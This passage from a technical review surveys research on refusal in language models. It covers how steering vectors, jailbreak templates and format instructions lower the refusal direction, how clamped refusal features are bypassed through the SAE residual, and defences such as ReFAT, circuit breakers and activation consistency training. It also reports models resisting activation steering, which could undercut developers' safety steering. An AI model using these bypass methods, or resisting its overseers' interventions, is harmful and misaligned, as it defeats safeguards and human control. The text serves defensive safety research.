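A developer can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Li and colleagues steered six open models, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, which they had not chosen for any connection to refusal. They derived each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing the trait and the other not. They then measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. This was not measured in the 2024 experiments on Claude.

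On plainly worded requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Its effects were much larger when Li and colleagues put the requests into simple, well-known jailbreak templates, raising the rate by as much as 57 points or lowering it by as much as 50, depending on the model and the trait. In one of the worst cases, steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a template brought it to 80%.

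The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect. Sycophancy would understandably make a model more compliant, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or towards hostility to LGBTQ people made models refuse more. The angle between the trait's vector and the refusal direction did predict the effect. Steering weakened refusals when the vector pointed partly against the refusal direction and strengthened them when it pointed partly along it.

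In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering changed attack success under one of the templates. In the largest model, each 0.1 decrease in that similarity was associated with about 19 more percentage points of attack success per unit of steering strength. In the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, there was no relationship.

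Here the push reduces the refusal signal, whereas in the first sum it outweighed the signal. Suppose a vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction. Adding it lowers the activation along that direction by 10 × 0.2 = 2. If the refusal signal starts at 4 and support for complying is 1.5, the signal falls to 2, which is still enough for the model to refuse. A weak jailbreak that lowers the signal by another 1 would then make the model comply, although neither the vector nor the jailbreak would have worked alone. That may be why the templates made steering so much more harmful.

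Claude's scam-email feature could have worked in either or both of these ways. To find out, Templeton and colleagues would have had to measure Claude's refusal features while clamping the scam-email feature.

If the overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing it from the steering vector should repair the damage. Li and colleagues found that this helped. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), the repair proved much less reliable. They compared it with removing a different direction, which they found by optimisation. If v is the steering vector and q is the direction to remove, with length one, the repaired vector is

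v* = v − (q·v)q

They adjusted q so that the model steered with v* would be at least as likely as the unsteered model to start refusing a harmful request, while still showing the trait and refusing no more harmless requests than before. The table gives attack success rates for three traits and seven kinds of test, from plain requests to attacks that adapt to the model.

| | Qwen2.5 7B, mean | Qwen2.5 7B, worst | Qwen2.5 14B, mean | Qwen2.5 14B, worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Llama 3.1 8B, worst |
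|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 43.5% | 9.0% | 20.6% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 63.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 12.5% | 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 61.4% | 18.8% | 35.9% | 10.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised direction removed | 15.7% | 29.5% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the refusal direction from the steering vector helped much only in the larger Qwen model. In Llama, the worst case was as bad as with no repair. This fits the evidence that refusal depends on several directions, since a vector with one of them removed can still interfere with the others. The optimised direction worked far better, bringing both Qwen models below their unsteered rates.

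Li and Kasneci used weak steering to look for this direction, at half strength in two of the models and quarter strength in the third, because a model's response to weak steering is roughly proportional to the steering's strength. The simple sum is a reasonable guide in that range, but it becomes less reliable as the steering gets stronger, and the clamps on Claude were very large.

### What a user can do with text alone

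A user who can only send text can't hold a feature at a chosen value, but the right text can still lower it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, looked for this in three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 400 harmful requests and applied four kinds of attack, which ranged from text optimised by computer to jailbreaks that people had written by hand. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured how the disguise had moved the model's activations:

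shift = (mean activation with the attack) − (mean activation without it)

All four kinds of attack moved the activations partly in the direction opposite to the refusal feature, much more than chance would explain, even though the attacks look very different as text.

Yu and colleagues then tried restoring the refusal feature. For each successful attack, they reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average on the undisguised requests and left everything else unchanged. In the earlier two-number example, where the first number is the amount of refusal, an attack might move a harmful request from (3, 1) to (1.5, 2), and the reset would move it to (3, 2). Attack success fell sharply for all four kinds of attack in all three models, and the quality of the models' writing didn't decline. They then used this finding to train more robust models.

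They conclude that lowering the refusal feature is a general mechanism behind jailbreaks. The reset is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it might stop an attack that had worked in some other way. Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga by raising the same kind of feature to about the level that harmful requests produce. The shifts in activations don't have this problem, and they make it likely that lowering the feature is at least part of how these attacks work. But the shifts are averages over successful attacks on small models from 2023 and 2024, so some attacks may not have lowered the feature at all.

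It is also unclear whether an attack stops a model from recognizing harm or only from refusing. Yu and colleagues treat the refusal feature as a measure of how harmful a request seems to the model, which implies that an attack makes the request seem harmless. But Zhao and colleagues found that a model accepted some harmful requests even though its activations for them were still grouped with those for other harmful requests. An attack could therefore weaken the refusal feature while the model still represents the request as harmful.

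A prompt can have this effect without being an attack. In the experiment on hazardous knowledge, Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused a question in multiple-choice form, including questions it usually refused in open-ended form. For those questions, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03, and a set of plainly harmful requests scored about 0.34.

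The main cause was an ordinary instruction about the format of the answer, not the options themselves. This instruction lowered the probability that the reply would open like a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question, without restricting the format, left the probability at 0.34 or higher.

Part of this drop is expected because a strict format leaves a model little room to begin with "I cannot". The lower cosine similarity is better evidence that the refusal signal itself was weaker, though a cosine can also fall because other parts of the activation have grown. To test the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to choosing an answer. This raised the probability of the refusal opening only from under 0.01 to about 0.05, so those heads account for a small part of the effect.

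The practical danger is limited, because somebody who asks a multiple-choice question has to supply the possible answers and learns only which one the model picks. The evidence is clearer for Llama than for Qwen3-8B. The format instruction had a similar effect on Qwen's replies, but Qwen's refusal signal was weak in both forms, and switching off attention heads didn't bring refusals back. Still, the format instruction lowered Llama's refusal signal on hazardous questions almost to the level for harmless ones, even though nobody designed it to get past a safeguard.

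## Does holding refusal features on guarantee refusal?

Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that attacks work by lowering a refusal feature. If so, clamping the feature at a high value should defeat them, but only if the model has no other way of reaching the harmful answer. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) distinguish between a causal handle and a complete bottleneck. A set of features is a causal handle if changing the features changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck if, while the features stay clamped, no small change elsewhere in the activations brings the old behaviour back.

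If a model stops complying with harmful requests when its refusal features are held on, those features clearly affect refusal. But some prompts may still lead the model to comply through other mechanisms while the features stay on. An initial test of how often the model refuses won't show whether such prompts exist, so testers need to search for them.

Refusal rates measured with refusal features clamped on show that these features can be used to influence whether a model refuses, which is no longer in doubt.

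### Looking for the other road

Cui and colleagues clamped a set of refusal features across several layers of Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024. With the clamp on, they asked whether a small extra change to the activations could make the model answer again while leaving the clamped features roughly unchanged.

This test is only informative for prompts where the clamp made the difference. Of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the clamped model refused 203. For 179 of those, the model had already refused or added a safety warning without the clamp. That left 24 strict test cases, in which the model answered freely without the clamp and refused with it. (The clamped model also failed to refuse 317 of the requests, so this was not a strong defence to begin with.)

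The model went back to not refusing in 23 of the 24 cases. On HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, 43 of 159 prompts met the same conditions, and the model went back to not refusing on all 43. The extra change in the HarmBench test was about 5% as large as the activation.

One objection is that the clamp covered too few features. In separate tests at a single layer, Cui and colleagues clamped increasingly large sets of features and identified the strict cases again for each set.

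| Features clamped | Strict cases | Non-refusal returned | Reply close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 10 | 36 | 36 | 27 |
| 20 | 45 | 42 | 31 |
| 40 | 62 | 61 | 23 |
| 61 | 64 | 64 | 8 |

Clamping more features made the model refuse more requests but did not make the refusals harder to undo. The falling numbers in the last column are not reassuring, because Cui and colleagues attribute them to the general damage that broad clamps do to the model's output, and they used a looser definition of refusal for sets of 30 or more features.

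They ran a parallel test on suppressed knowledge, using biology questions from WMDP and a model they describe only as "Gemma-scale". Here the clamp held biology features down to make the model answer incorrectly. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options, and counted each order in which the clamp made the answer wrong as one case. The right answer returned in 90 of 91 cases, with no measurable change in the clamped features. Several cases can come from the same question, though, so 91 overstates the independent evidence.

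The same thing happened on a task unrelated to safety. GPT-2 Small can usually identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Clamping the features that help it do this made it choose the wrong name in 37 cases, and the right name returned in all 37.

### The part that clamping leaves alone

Other SAE features may have brought the answers back, since refusal features can back one another up. The clamped features could also have contributed, because in the 24 AdvBench cases they had moved by 13% on average, nearly all of it downwards. Cui and colleagues tested both explanations by splitting each change into parts and applying the parts separately, with the clamp still on.

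| Part of the change applied | Non-refusal returned (of 24) |
|---|---|
| All of it | 23 |
| Reconstruction residual | 23 |
| SAE features outside the clamp | 2 |
| Clamped features | 0 |

The reconstruction residual did almost all the work. The standard way of clamping explains why it could:

x' = x̂_c + (x − x̂)

Here x̂_c is the SAE's reconstruction x̂ with the chosen features set to their clamped values. The term in brackets is the residual, the part of the original activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, and it carries over unchanged into the new activation.

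Take an activation of three numbers, (1, 1, 0.5), and an SAE with one feature for the first number, one for the second and none for the third. The reconstruction is (1, 1, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 0.5). Clamping the first feature at 3 gives

x' = (3, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (3, 1, 0.5)

Suppose the later layers refuse whenever a score, the first number plus twice the third, is above 2.5. The original activation scores 2, so the model answers, and the clamped activation scores 4, so the model refuses. If something then lowers the third number by 1, the score drops back to 2 and the model answers again, even though the values of both SAE features stay the same.

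Engineers keep the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, because discarding it would mix damage from the imperfect reconstruction into the measured effect of the clamp (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). This is sound experimental practice, but in a defence it leaves that part of the activation unguarded.

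Evidence also suggests that the residual contains more than noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the model's activations, and that some of it persists as SAEs get larger. SAEs may capture refusal especially poorly. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model from a few features. The paper proposed training the SAE on chat data.

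Still, the finding about the residual is partly a consequence of how the test works. An SAE learns to describe the activations that ordinary text produces. A small artificial change that resembles none of them may barely affect any feature, and whatever the features don't capture counts as residual by definition. So the result shows convincingly that an SAE can miss a change that undoes a refusal, but it is weaker evidence for Cui and colleagues' suggestion that the information needed for the harmful answer was already in the residual.

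Dropping the SAE would not solve the problem either. Adding a refusal direction to the activation, as Arditi and colleagues did, also leaves everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. An activation in a model of this size has around two thousand numbers, and holding 20 features fixed constrains at most 20 directions in that space. Some small change in the remaining directions could very probably still alter the reply.

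### Finding a track or building one

The other route may not have existed before anyone looked for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can change a model's answer by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model doesn't use on such inputs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give a worked example in which an activation has three numbers. The later layers ignore the first number and output the sum of the other two. Input A produces (2, 0, 1), so its output is 1, and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so its output is 0. The second number is 0 for both inputs. If a researcher copies A's value into B along the direction (1, 1, 0), B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The experiment appears to succeed even though the third number, which caused the original difference in output, is still 0.

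Interventions optimised for effect are particularly prone to overshoot what a model does by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured this with a film review and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Changing the model's final activation along one learned direction moved its answer three times as far as swapping the whole review for one of the opposite sentiment. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training goal, from the largest possible effect to the network's own effect.

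Cui and colleagues looked for changes that would restore a known target, either the unclamped model's reply or the correct option. This matters most for the biology result, because a strong enough change can probably make a model choose any given option, whether or not it knows the answer. It would help to know how often the same test could make the model choose a wrong option picked in advance.

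*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides better evidence that the knowledge survives, without searching for a workaround. Suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but it could still understand the language, and its general reasoning was intact.

A clamp on refusal features fails as a defence if an attacker can find a route around it, whether that route is new or one the model already uses. The difference matters for predicting whether ordinary prompts will bypass the clamp, because a route the model already uses is easier to reach with text.

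### How good is the evidence?

The main AdvBench result comes from only 24 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (80% to 99%), but even 80% would be a bad result for a safeguard.

The labels are a bigger problem because the detector searched for stock phrases, so a reply it counted as a non-refusal may still be useless. Only 15 of the 24 recovered AdvBench replies were close to what the model had written without the clamp, or 12 by a stricter measure. On HarmBench, 19 of 43 were close. A separate automatic check of the opening of each of the 24 AdvBench replies classed 19 as non-refusals, four as partial refusals and one as a full refusal or broken text. Cui and colleagues had not finished labelling the replies by hand. We can be fairly confident that the refusals went away, but less confident about how often working harmful answers replaced them.

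In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) switched off large sets of refusal-related SAE features in several models and had two automatic judges score the replies. In Gemma 2 2B, with 1,600 features off, Llama Guard counted 47.7% of replies as coherent and unsafe. The second judge, which checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request, counted 0.8%. In the 9B version, the judges were much closer, at 22.2% and 16.6%. The 2B model had also lost much of its maths ability, and Luo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from models of that size.

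Their experiment switched refusal features off, whereas the Gemma-2B test held them on, so the Gemma-2B scores may not be inflated in the same way. Comparing the replies with the originals also gives some protection against counting nonsense as success. But obvious next steps would be to add a second judge of this kind and to test a larger model. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Cui and colleagues claim only that these routes exist in the settings they tested, and say that other dictionaries or broader clamps might do better.

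### What a user of a hosted model could do

Cui and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model can't alter its activations, so this test is a diagnostic rather than a practical attack.

They also tried changing only the input by adding material after the prompt, which is a little closer to what a user could do. This also brought back non-refusal, but it moved the clamped refusal features much further than the direct changes did. If text behaves similarly, a developer who monitors those features would have some chance of noticing. However, the added material isn't close to a real prompt, because it didn't have to consist of actual words and finding it still required access to the model's internals.

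Some multi-turn attacks on Phi-3 Mini got past an active clamp using text alone, but it is unknown whether they worked through the residual.

A model can also get around steering on its own. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated subjects. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability and steered towards body positions, it began by writing about standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and, with the steering still on, explained probability fairly well.

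Recoveries like this happened in 3.8% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies and in under 1% for each of the four smaller models. Telling the 70B model to get back on track if it noticed itself wandering raised its rate to 14.8%. A safety-trained model may not resist a refusal clamp in the same way, because refusing a harmful request isn't off topic. But McKenzie and colleagues warn that such resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer. Five models are too few to establish that resistance grows with size, but if it does, large hosted models would be the ones affected.

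### Closing more of the roads

Cui and colleagues suggest monitoring the residual as one of three ways to build a stronger defence. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tried something similar with an image model, applying steering only where the SAE's reconstruction was good enough. This prevented harmful steering on unfamiliar images but also meant that fewer of them were steered. A refusal control couldn't switch off steering when the reconstruction was poor, because attackers could then bypass it by making the reconstruction worse. It would have to refuse the request or pass it to another check, even when the request was harmless but unusual.

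Small changes to the residual would also be hard to detect. The upper figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is a residual that holds 35% of an activation's variance, which makes it roughly 59.2% as long as the activation. Adding a change 5% as long as the activation, in an unrelated direction, would raise that only to about 59.4%. Ordinary variation would hide such a small difference in length, so a monitor would have to recognise the direction of the change.

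There is little evidence that shrinking the residual with a better SAE would help, though it seems like a more direct fix. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared 13 SAEs at the same layer of a Gemma model and found that reconstruction quality did not reliably predict how well steering traded safety against usefulness. Another option is to discard the residual, which lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score by only about two points. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary whose residual has so little to do with predicting the next word that removing it improves the predictions. A refusal clamp on such a dictionary would be worth testing, though later layers could still introduce their own changes after the clamp.

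The second suggestion is to constrain the computation across several layers. The clamp that failed in 23 of 24 cases already covered features in more than one layer, so the constraint would have to reach well beyond a list of refusal features. Holding more of the activation in place leaves the model less able to do anything else. The test with 61 clamped features gives an idea of how much this can disrupt replies, as only 8 of its 64 recovered replies still resembled the original.

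The third is to train the defence against this kind of recovery. The developer repeatedly searches for changes that defeat it during training, which is expensive, and the result may hold only against the sort of change searched for. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), a paper on removing hazardous knowledge from models, gives reason to expect only modest protection from changing the model itself. Its method confines the removal to the parts of the model that it identifies as responsible for the knowledge. Under strong steering, the knowledge came back more slowly than with rival methods, but it came back in every case when the steering was strong enough.

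## Can training make refusal survive interference with its features?

A defence built by training changes the model's parameters, so, unlike a clamp, it stays in every copy of the model, and an attacker has to do some work to undo it. Yu and colleagues found that several kinds of attack lower the refusal feature, and they built a defence on that finding. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the feature while the model is learning to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it.

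### Learning to refuse without the refusal feature

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to respond well anyway. The expensive part is usually finding the attacks. ReFAT replaces the search with a subtraction. Every four training steps, it recomputes the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, since the direction moves as the parameters change. It then runs harmful requests through the model, removes the direction from the activations with probability p, and trains the model to refuse in either case. Harmless requests go through untouched. If E stands for an average over the training examples, the loss is

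loss = −p · E[log P(refusal | harmful request, feature removed)]
 − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | harmful request)]
 − E[log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

In the earlier toy example, where the first number is the amount of refusal, removing the direction changes a harmful prompt's activation from (3, 1) to (0, 1). The first number no longer indicates harm, so the model can lower its loss only by using evidence of harm in the rest of the activation.

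Training removes the feature only from harmful requests, so a model could learn the shortcut of refusing whenever the feature's value is exactly zero. A later test by Yu and colleagues makes this unlikely, because it set the feature to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero.

Three models were trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 safe XSTest questions, then attacked with 400 other harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judge models.

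| Attack | Llama 3 8B before | after | Mistral 7B before | after | Gemma 7B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 7.6 | 41.1 | 5.8 | 28.7 | 5.2 |
| Text optimised by computer | 27.1 | 13.3 | 63.5 | 16.6 | 61.4 | 11.6 |
| Rewriting by another model | 29.9 | 11.5 | 69.7 | 21.8 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
| Genetic search | 2.1 | 0.9 | 77.4 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Templates written by people | 7.1 | 5.5 | 72.9 | 6.5 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
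| Refusal feature removed | 53.3 | 10.4 | 85.6 | 21.1 | 92.8 | 18.8 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same data left the last attack succeeding 51%, 70% and 44% of the time, so most of the gain against it comes from removing the feature rather than from the extra examples. The side effects were small. MMLU accuracy changed by less than a point in each model, and only Mistral became noticeably more likely to refuse safe XSTest questions, with its compliance falling from 92.4% to 88.4%.

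ReFAT also takes little compute. It needs 1.5 forward passes for every one in ordinary fine-tuning, and no extra backward passes. A method that searches for attack text during training needs 2,566 forward passes. Yu and colleagues put the difference at about 1,700 times, which is right for forward passes, but counting backward passes too brings it closer to 1,000. Methods that search for changes to the activations or the input embeddings take about nine times as much compute as ReFAT.

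Yu and colleagues argue that subtracting the refusal feature can replace a search for the worst-case attack, because removing that feature is close to the worst thing an attacker could do to the activations. As evidence, they compared its effect with those of 99 random directions and found that it ranked near the top. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions will usually have little overlap with anything that matters to refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find other directions that control refusal at least as well as the difference in means does. Attacking a ReFAT model with those directions would be a more informative test.

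With the refusal feature removed, the trained Llama often began in a friendly tone, as if about to comply, and then refused. So its refusals no longer depended entirely on the first few words. The attacks that still worked often made the model switch to another language or to very informal English. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal feature from instructions in ordinary English, and they suggest using a more varied set of instructions.

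ReFAT therefore protects fairly well against people who can only send text and against people who erase this particular direction. The second protection matters for open-weight models, because erasing the direction is a popular way to remove their safeguards. But the five attacks didn't include further fine-tuning, which anyone with the parameters can also do.

### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

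Two methods from 2024 also work on activations during training. Latent adversarial training searches for a harmful change instead of assuming that it knows one. An optimiser looks for a limited change δ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the parameters so that the model behaves well in spite of it:

minimise over parameters [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(refusal | activations + δ) ]

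Yu and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model that another group had trained this way. It did better than ReFAT against optimised text (9.1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 13.3%) but worse against rewriting by another model (20.7%, compared with 11.5%). When they removed the refusal feature, 45.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10.4% for ReFAT. This weakness is surprising in a method that trains against changes to activations, but the two models had different training data, and only ReFAT had been trained against this exact attack.

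Circuit breakers disrupt the processing behind a harmful answer instead of training the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training that aims to keep the model's activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them perpendicular to their original values on harmful text, so that later layers can no longer use the information they need for a harmful answer. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) might become (−1, 3), whose dot product with the original is zero. A model disrupted in this way can't give useful instructions for a harmful request even if its refusal has been switched off.

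Both methods have held up less well against people who have the parameters. *Deep Ignorance* cites a 2025 benchmark by Che and colleagues in which circuit breaking resisted tampering better than its rivals. But the paper also reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo the existing techniques, which is little work for anyone able to run the model. Adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking made little difference overall, though the combination tended to resist some text attacks better.

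### The first words of a refusal

These defences rely on ordinary training putting much of refusal into one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) investigates why it does, using OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The copy that had only learned to predict text rarely refused, and erasing the difference in means hardly changed its behaviour. A working refusal direction was present after the first round of fine-tuning on example conversations and kept nearly the same orientation through the later rounds.

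Labunets traces the concentration to the repetitive way refusals begin. When a model trains on a refusal whose first token is r, the loss on that token pushes the last layer's activation by an amount proportional to

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, and the sum is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the probability p the model currently gives each one. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", w_r is the same each time. The pushes then share a component, so the model can make most of the required change by moving its activations in one direction.

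Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of vectors is. If we stack the vectors as rows of a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the spread along a series of perpendicular directions, then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 for vectors that all lie along one line and 4 for vectors spread equally over four directions. If the squared singular values are 9 and 1, the stable rank is only about 1.1, although the vectors span two dimensions.

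For the first tokens themselves, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if 16 openings are equally common, it is 16. The activations are far more concentrated than in the second case. Labunets subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the activations on 60 harmful prompts and found stable ranks of about 1 to 3.

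To connect training with the refusal direction, Labunets took single tiny training steps towards refusing and measured how the activations moved. They moved along the refusal direction, while steps towards complying, or towards random English words, moved them the opposite way. The match was good for the average movement but only partial for the finer structure, especially in the middle layers, where erasing the direction damages refusal most.

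In the last experiment, Labunets turned this into a defence by pairing 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and fine-tuning a separate copy of OLMo on each version. To keep the comparison fair, Labunets stopped training each copy at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings gave a higher stable rank, and erasing a single direction then removed fewer refusals.

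This change only requires rewriting the training data, but Labunets thinks it is unlikely to be a complete defence. The attacker in these tests erased one direction, and an attacker who knows that refusal has spread over several can erase several, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in Gemma 2 2B. The study also covers only one model, with a billion parameters, and uses very small sets of prompts. However, Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker and makes the test stricter in that respect.

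String matching would miss many of these varied refusals, so a developer using this defence would need a judge model to detect them, as Labunets did. For open-weight models, the method makes one well-known attack harder but offers no obvious protection against fine-tuning.

### Matching a disguised request to the plain one

Reasoning models need a defence that holds through hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. Training on examples of safe reasoning is expensive, and it may only teach the model to refuse when its reasoning looks safe. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) avoid both problems in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* by training only on the moment before the reasoning starts.

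The method uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The wording differs, but both prompts end with the same few template tokens, usually about six. The original model reads the plain request once, and the software stores its activations at those tokens. The model in training then reads the disguised request, and the loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, summed over every layer and shared token:

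loss = Σ ‖h(disguised request) − h₀(plain request)‖²

Suppose the plain request's activation is (3, 1) and the disguise moves it to (1.5, 2), as in the earlier example of an attack. The squared distance between them is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, and training pulls the activation back towards (3, 1). This loss corrects the whole activation, whereas Yu and colleagues' reset corrected only the refusal direction. A second term keeps activations on harmless prompts where they were. Training uses no example refusals. The model learns to treat the disguised request as it treats the plain one, which helps only if it refuses the plain one.

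About 100 pairs were enough for each model. Shah and colleagues then trained a separate language model to attack each defended model. They gave the attacker 40 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. They compared the method with output training, which teaches the model to respond to a disguised request with the reasoning and answer for the plain version.

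| Model | Attack success, no defence | Output training | Activation training | MMLU before | MMLU after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 70.1% |

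These are strong results against an attacker that learns from its failures, which few of the defences discussed so far have been tested against. But the loss in accuracy is larger than Shah and colleagues imply by calling it "a few points". Three of the five models lost more than five points on MMLU, which doesn't measure over-refusal. The same kind of training was much less effective against prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. A trained attacker with eight attempts still succeeded on 37% of the examples against GPT-OSS-20B and on nearly all of them against Gemma.

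Shah and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. All five models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those with output training lost much of their protection. In a harder test, Qwen3-8B was also given the first sentence of a harmful answer, and it refused all 82 requests. Yang and colleagues had found that written reasoning could either preserve a refusal despite steering or undermine it, but in these tests the early activations had more influence than the text.

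Someone who can change activations can reverse the effect of this training, at least in two Qwen3 models. To see what the training had done, Shah and colleagues averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens, which gave one direction per layer. They then added these directions to the original model's activations and subtracted them from the trained model's. In Qwen3-8B at a strength of 10, the original model refused every disguised request and the trained model refused 1.2% of them, so the two had swapped behaviour. The same happened in Qwen3-1.7B at a strength of 20.

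The results were less clear in the other three models. Subtracting the direction lowered refusals to 5% in Phi-4-reasoning, but a fair number of the replies were empty. In Gemma, refusals stayed at 98% after subtraction. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the direction produced refusals about half the time, and subtracting it gave no usable result. Shah and colleagues expect better settings to help, although the defence may also be less linear in those models.

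The subtraction is of little use as an attack, because computing the direction requires the original model, which an attacker could simply use instead. The result still matters because protection that lies mostly along one direction is easy to remove once someone finds that direction, and someone with only the trained model might find it another way, such as by difference in means. Shah and colleagues also say they don't know how well the defence holds up after further fine-tuning. The defence therefore suits hosted models, where attackers can interact only through text, much better than open-weight ones.

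The direction might also be useful to developers. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B at a strength of 5 raised refusals of disguised requests to 61% and caused no refusals on the harmless test prompts. At a strength of 10, the model refused 21% of the harmless prompts. The lower strength gave a better trade-off than the clamp on Phi-3 Mini, though the model still did not refuse 39% of the disguised requests.

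### Recovering while the steering is still on

A model that detected interference and corrected for it would not need a separate defence for each direction. McKenzie and colleagues saw a weak form of this ability in Llama 3.3 70B, which occasionally recovered from off-topic steering without having been trained to do so. The models never restarted an answer in 7,892 replies without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts.

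The model seems to notice the problem mainly by reading what it has written. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. The copy corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. About 95% of the copy's corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. This makes it more plausible that when Claude condemned its own abuse under the hatred clamp, it did so because it had just read what it wrote.

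It is harder to explain what happens after the correction by the model's reading of earlier text alone. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of replies that continued under steering from different starting points. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. So recent relevant text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the correction's particular wording or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

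This self-correction offers limited protection. Someone who can steer a model can also choose the strength, and recoveries were most common at moderate strengths. Stronger steering made the output too repetitive to recover. They could also weaken the ability, since setting 26 associated SAE features to zero cut the rate of successful corrections by about a quarter. And because the model detects the problem by reading its own output, it may already have written half of a harmful answer before it corrects itself.

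Training hasn't yet made models better at correcting themselves under steering. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of a model catching its own mistake. The model then restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. It had learned to produce text in the form of a correction, but perhaps not how to correct its mistakes. They suggest training the model while it is being steered.

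If this training works, it could also make refusal features harder for developers to clamp, because a model cannot distinguish a developer's changes to its activations from an attacker's. Developers might even need to train this resistance away. But McKenzie and colleagues do not establish how models respond to steering towards harmful content.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Every defence so far leaves the harmful ability in the model. If the model had never learned that ability, steering could not bring it out.

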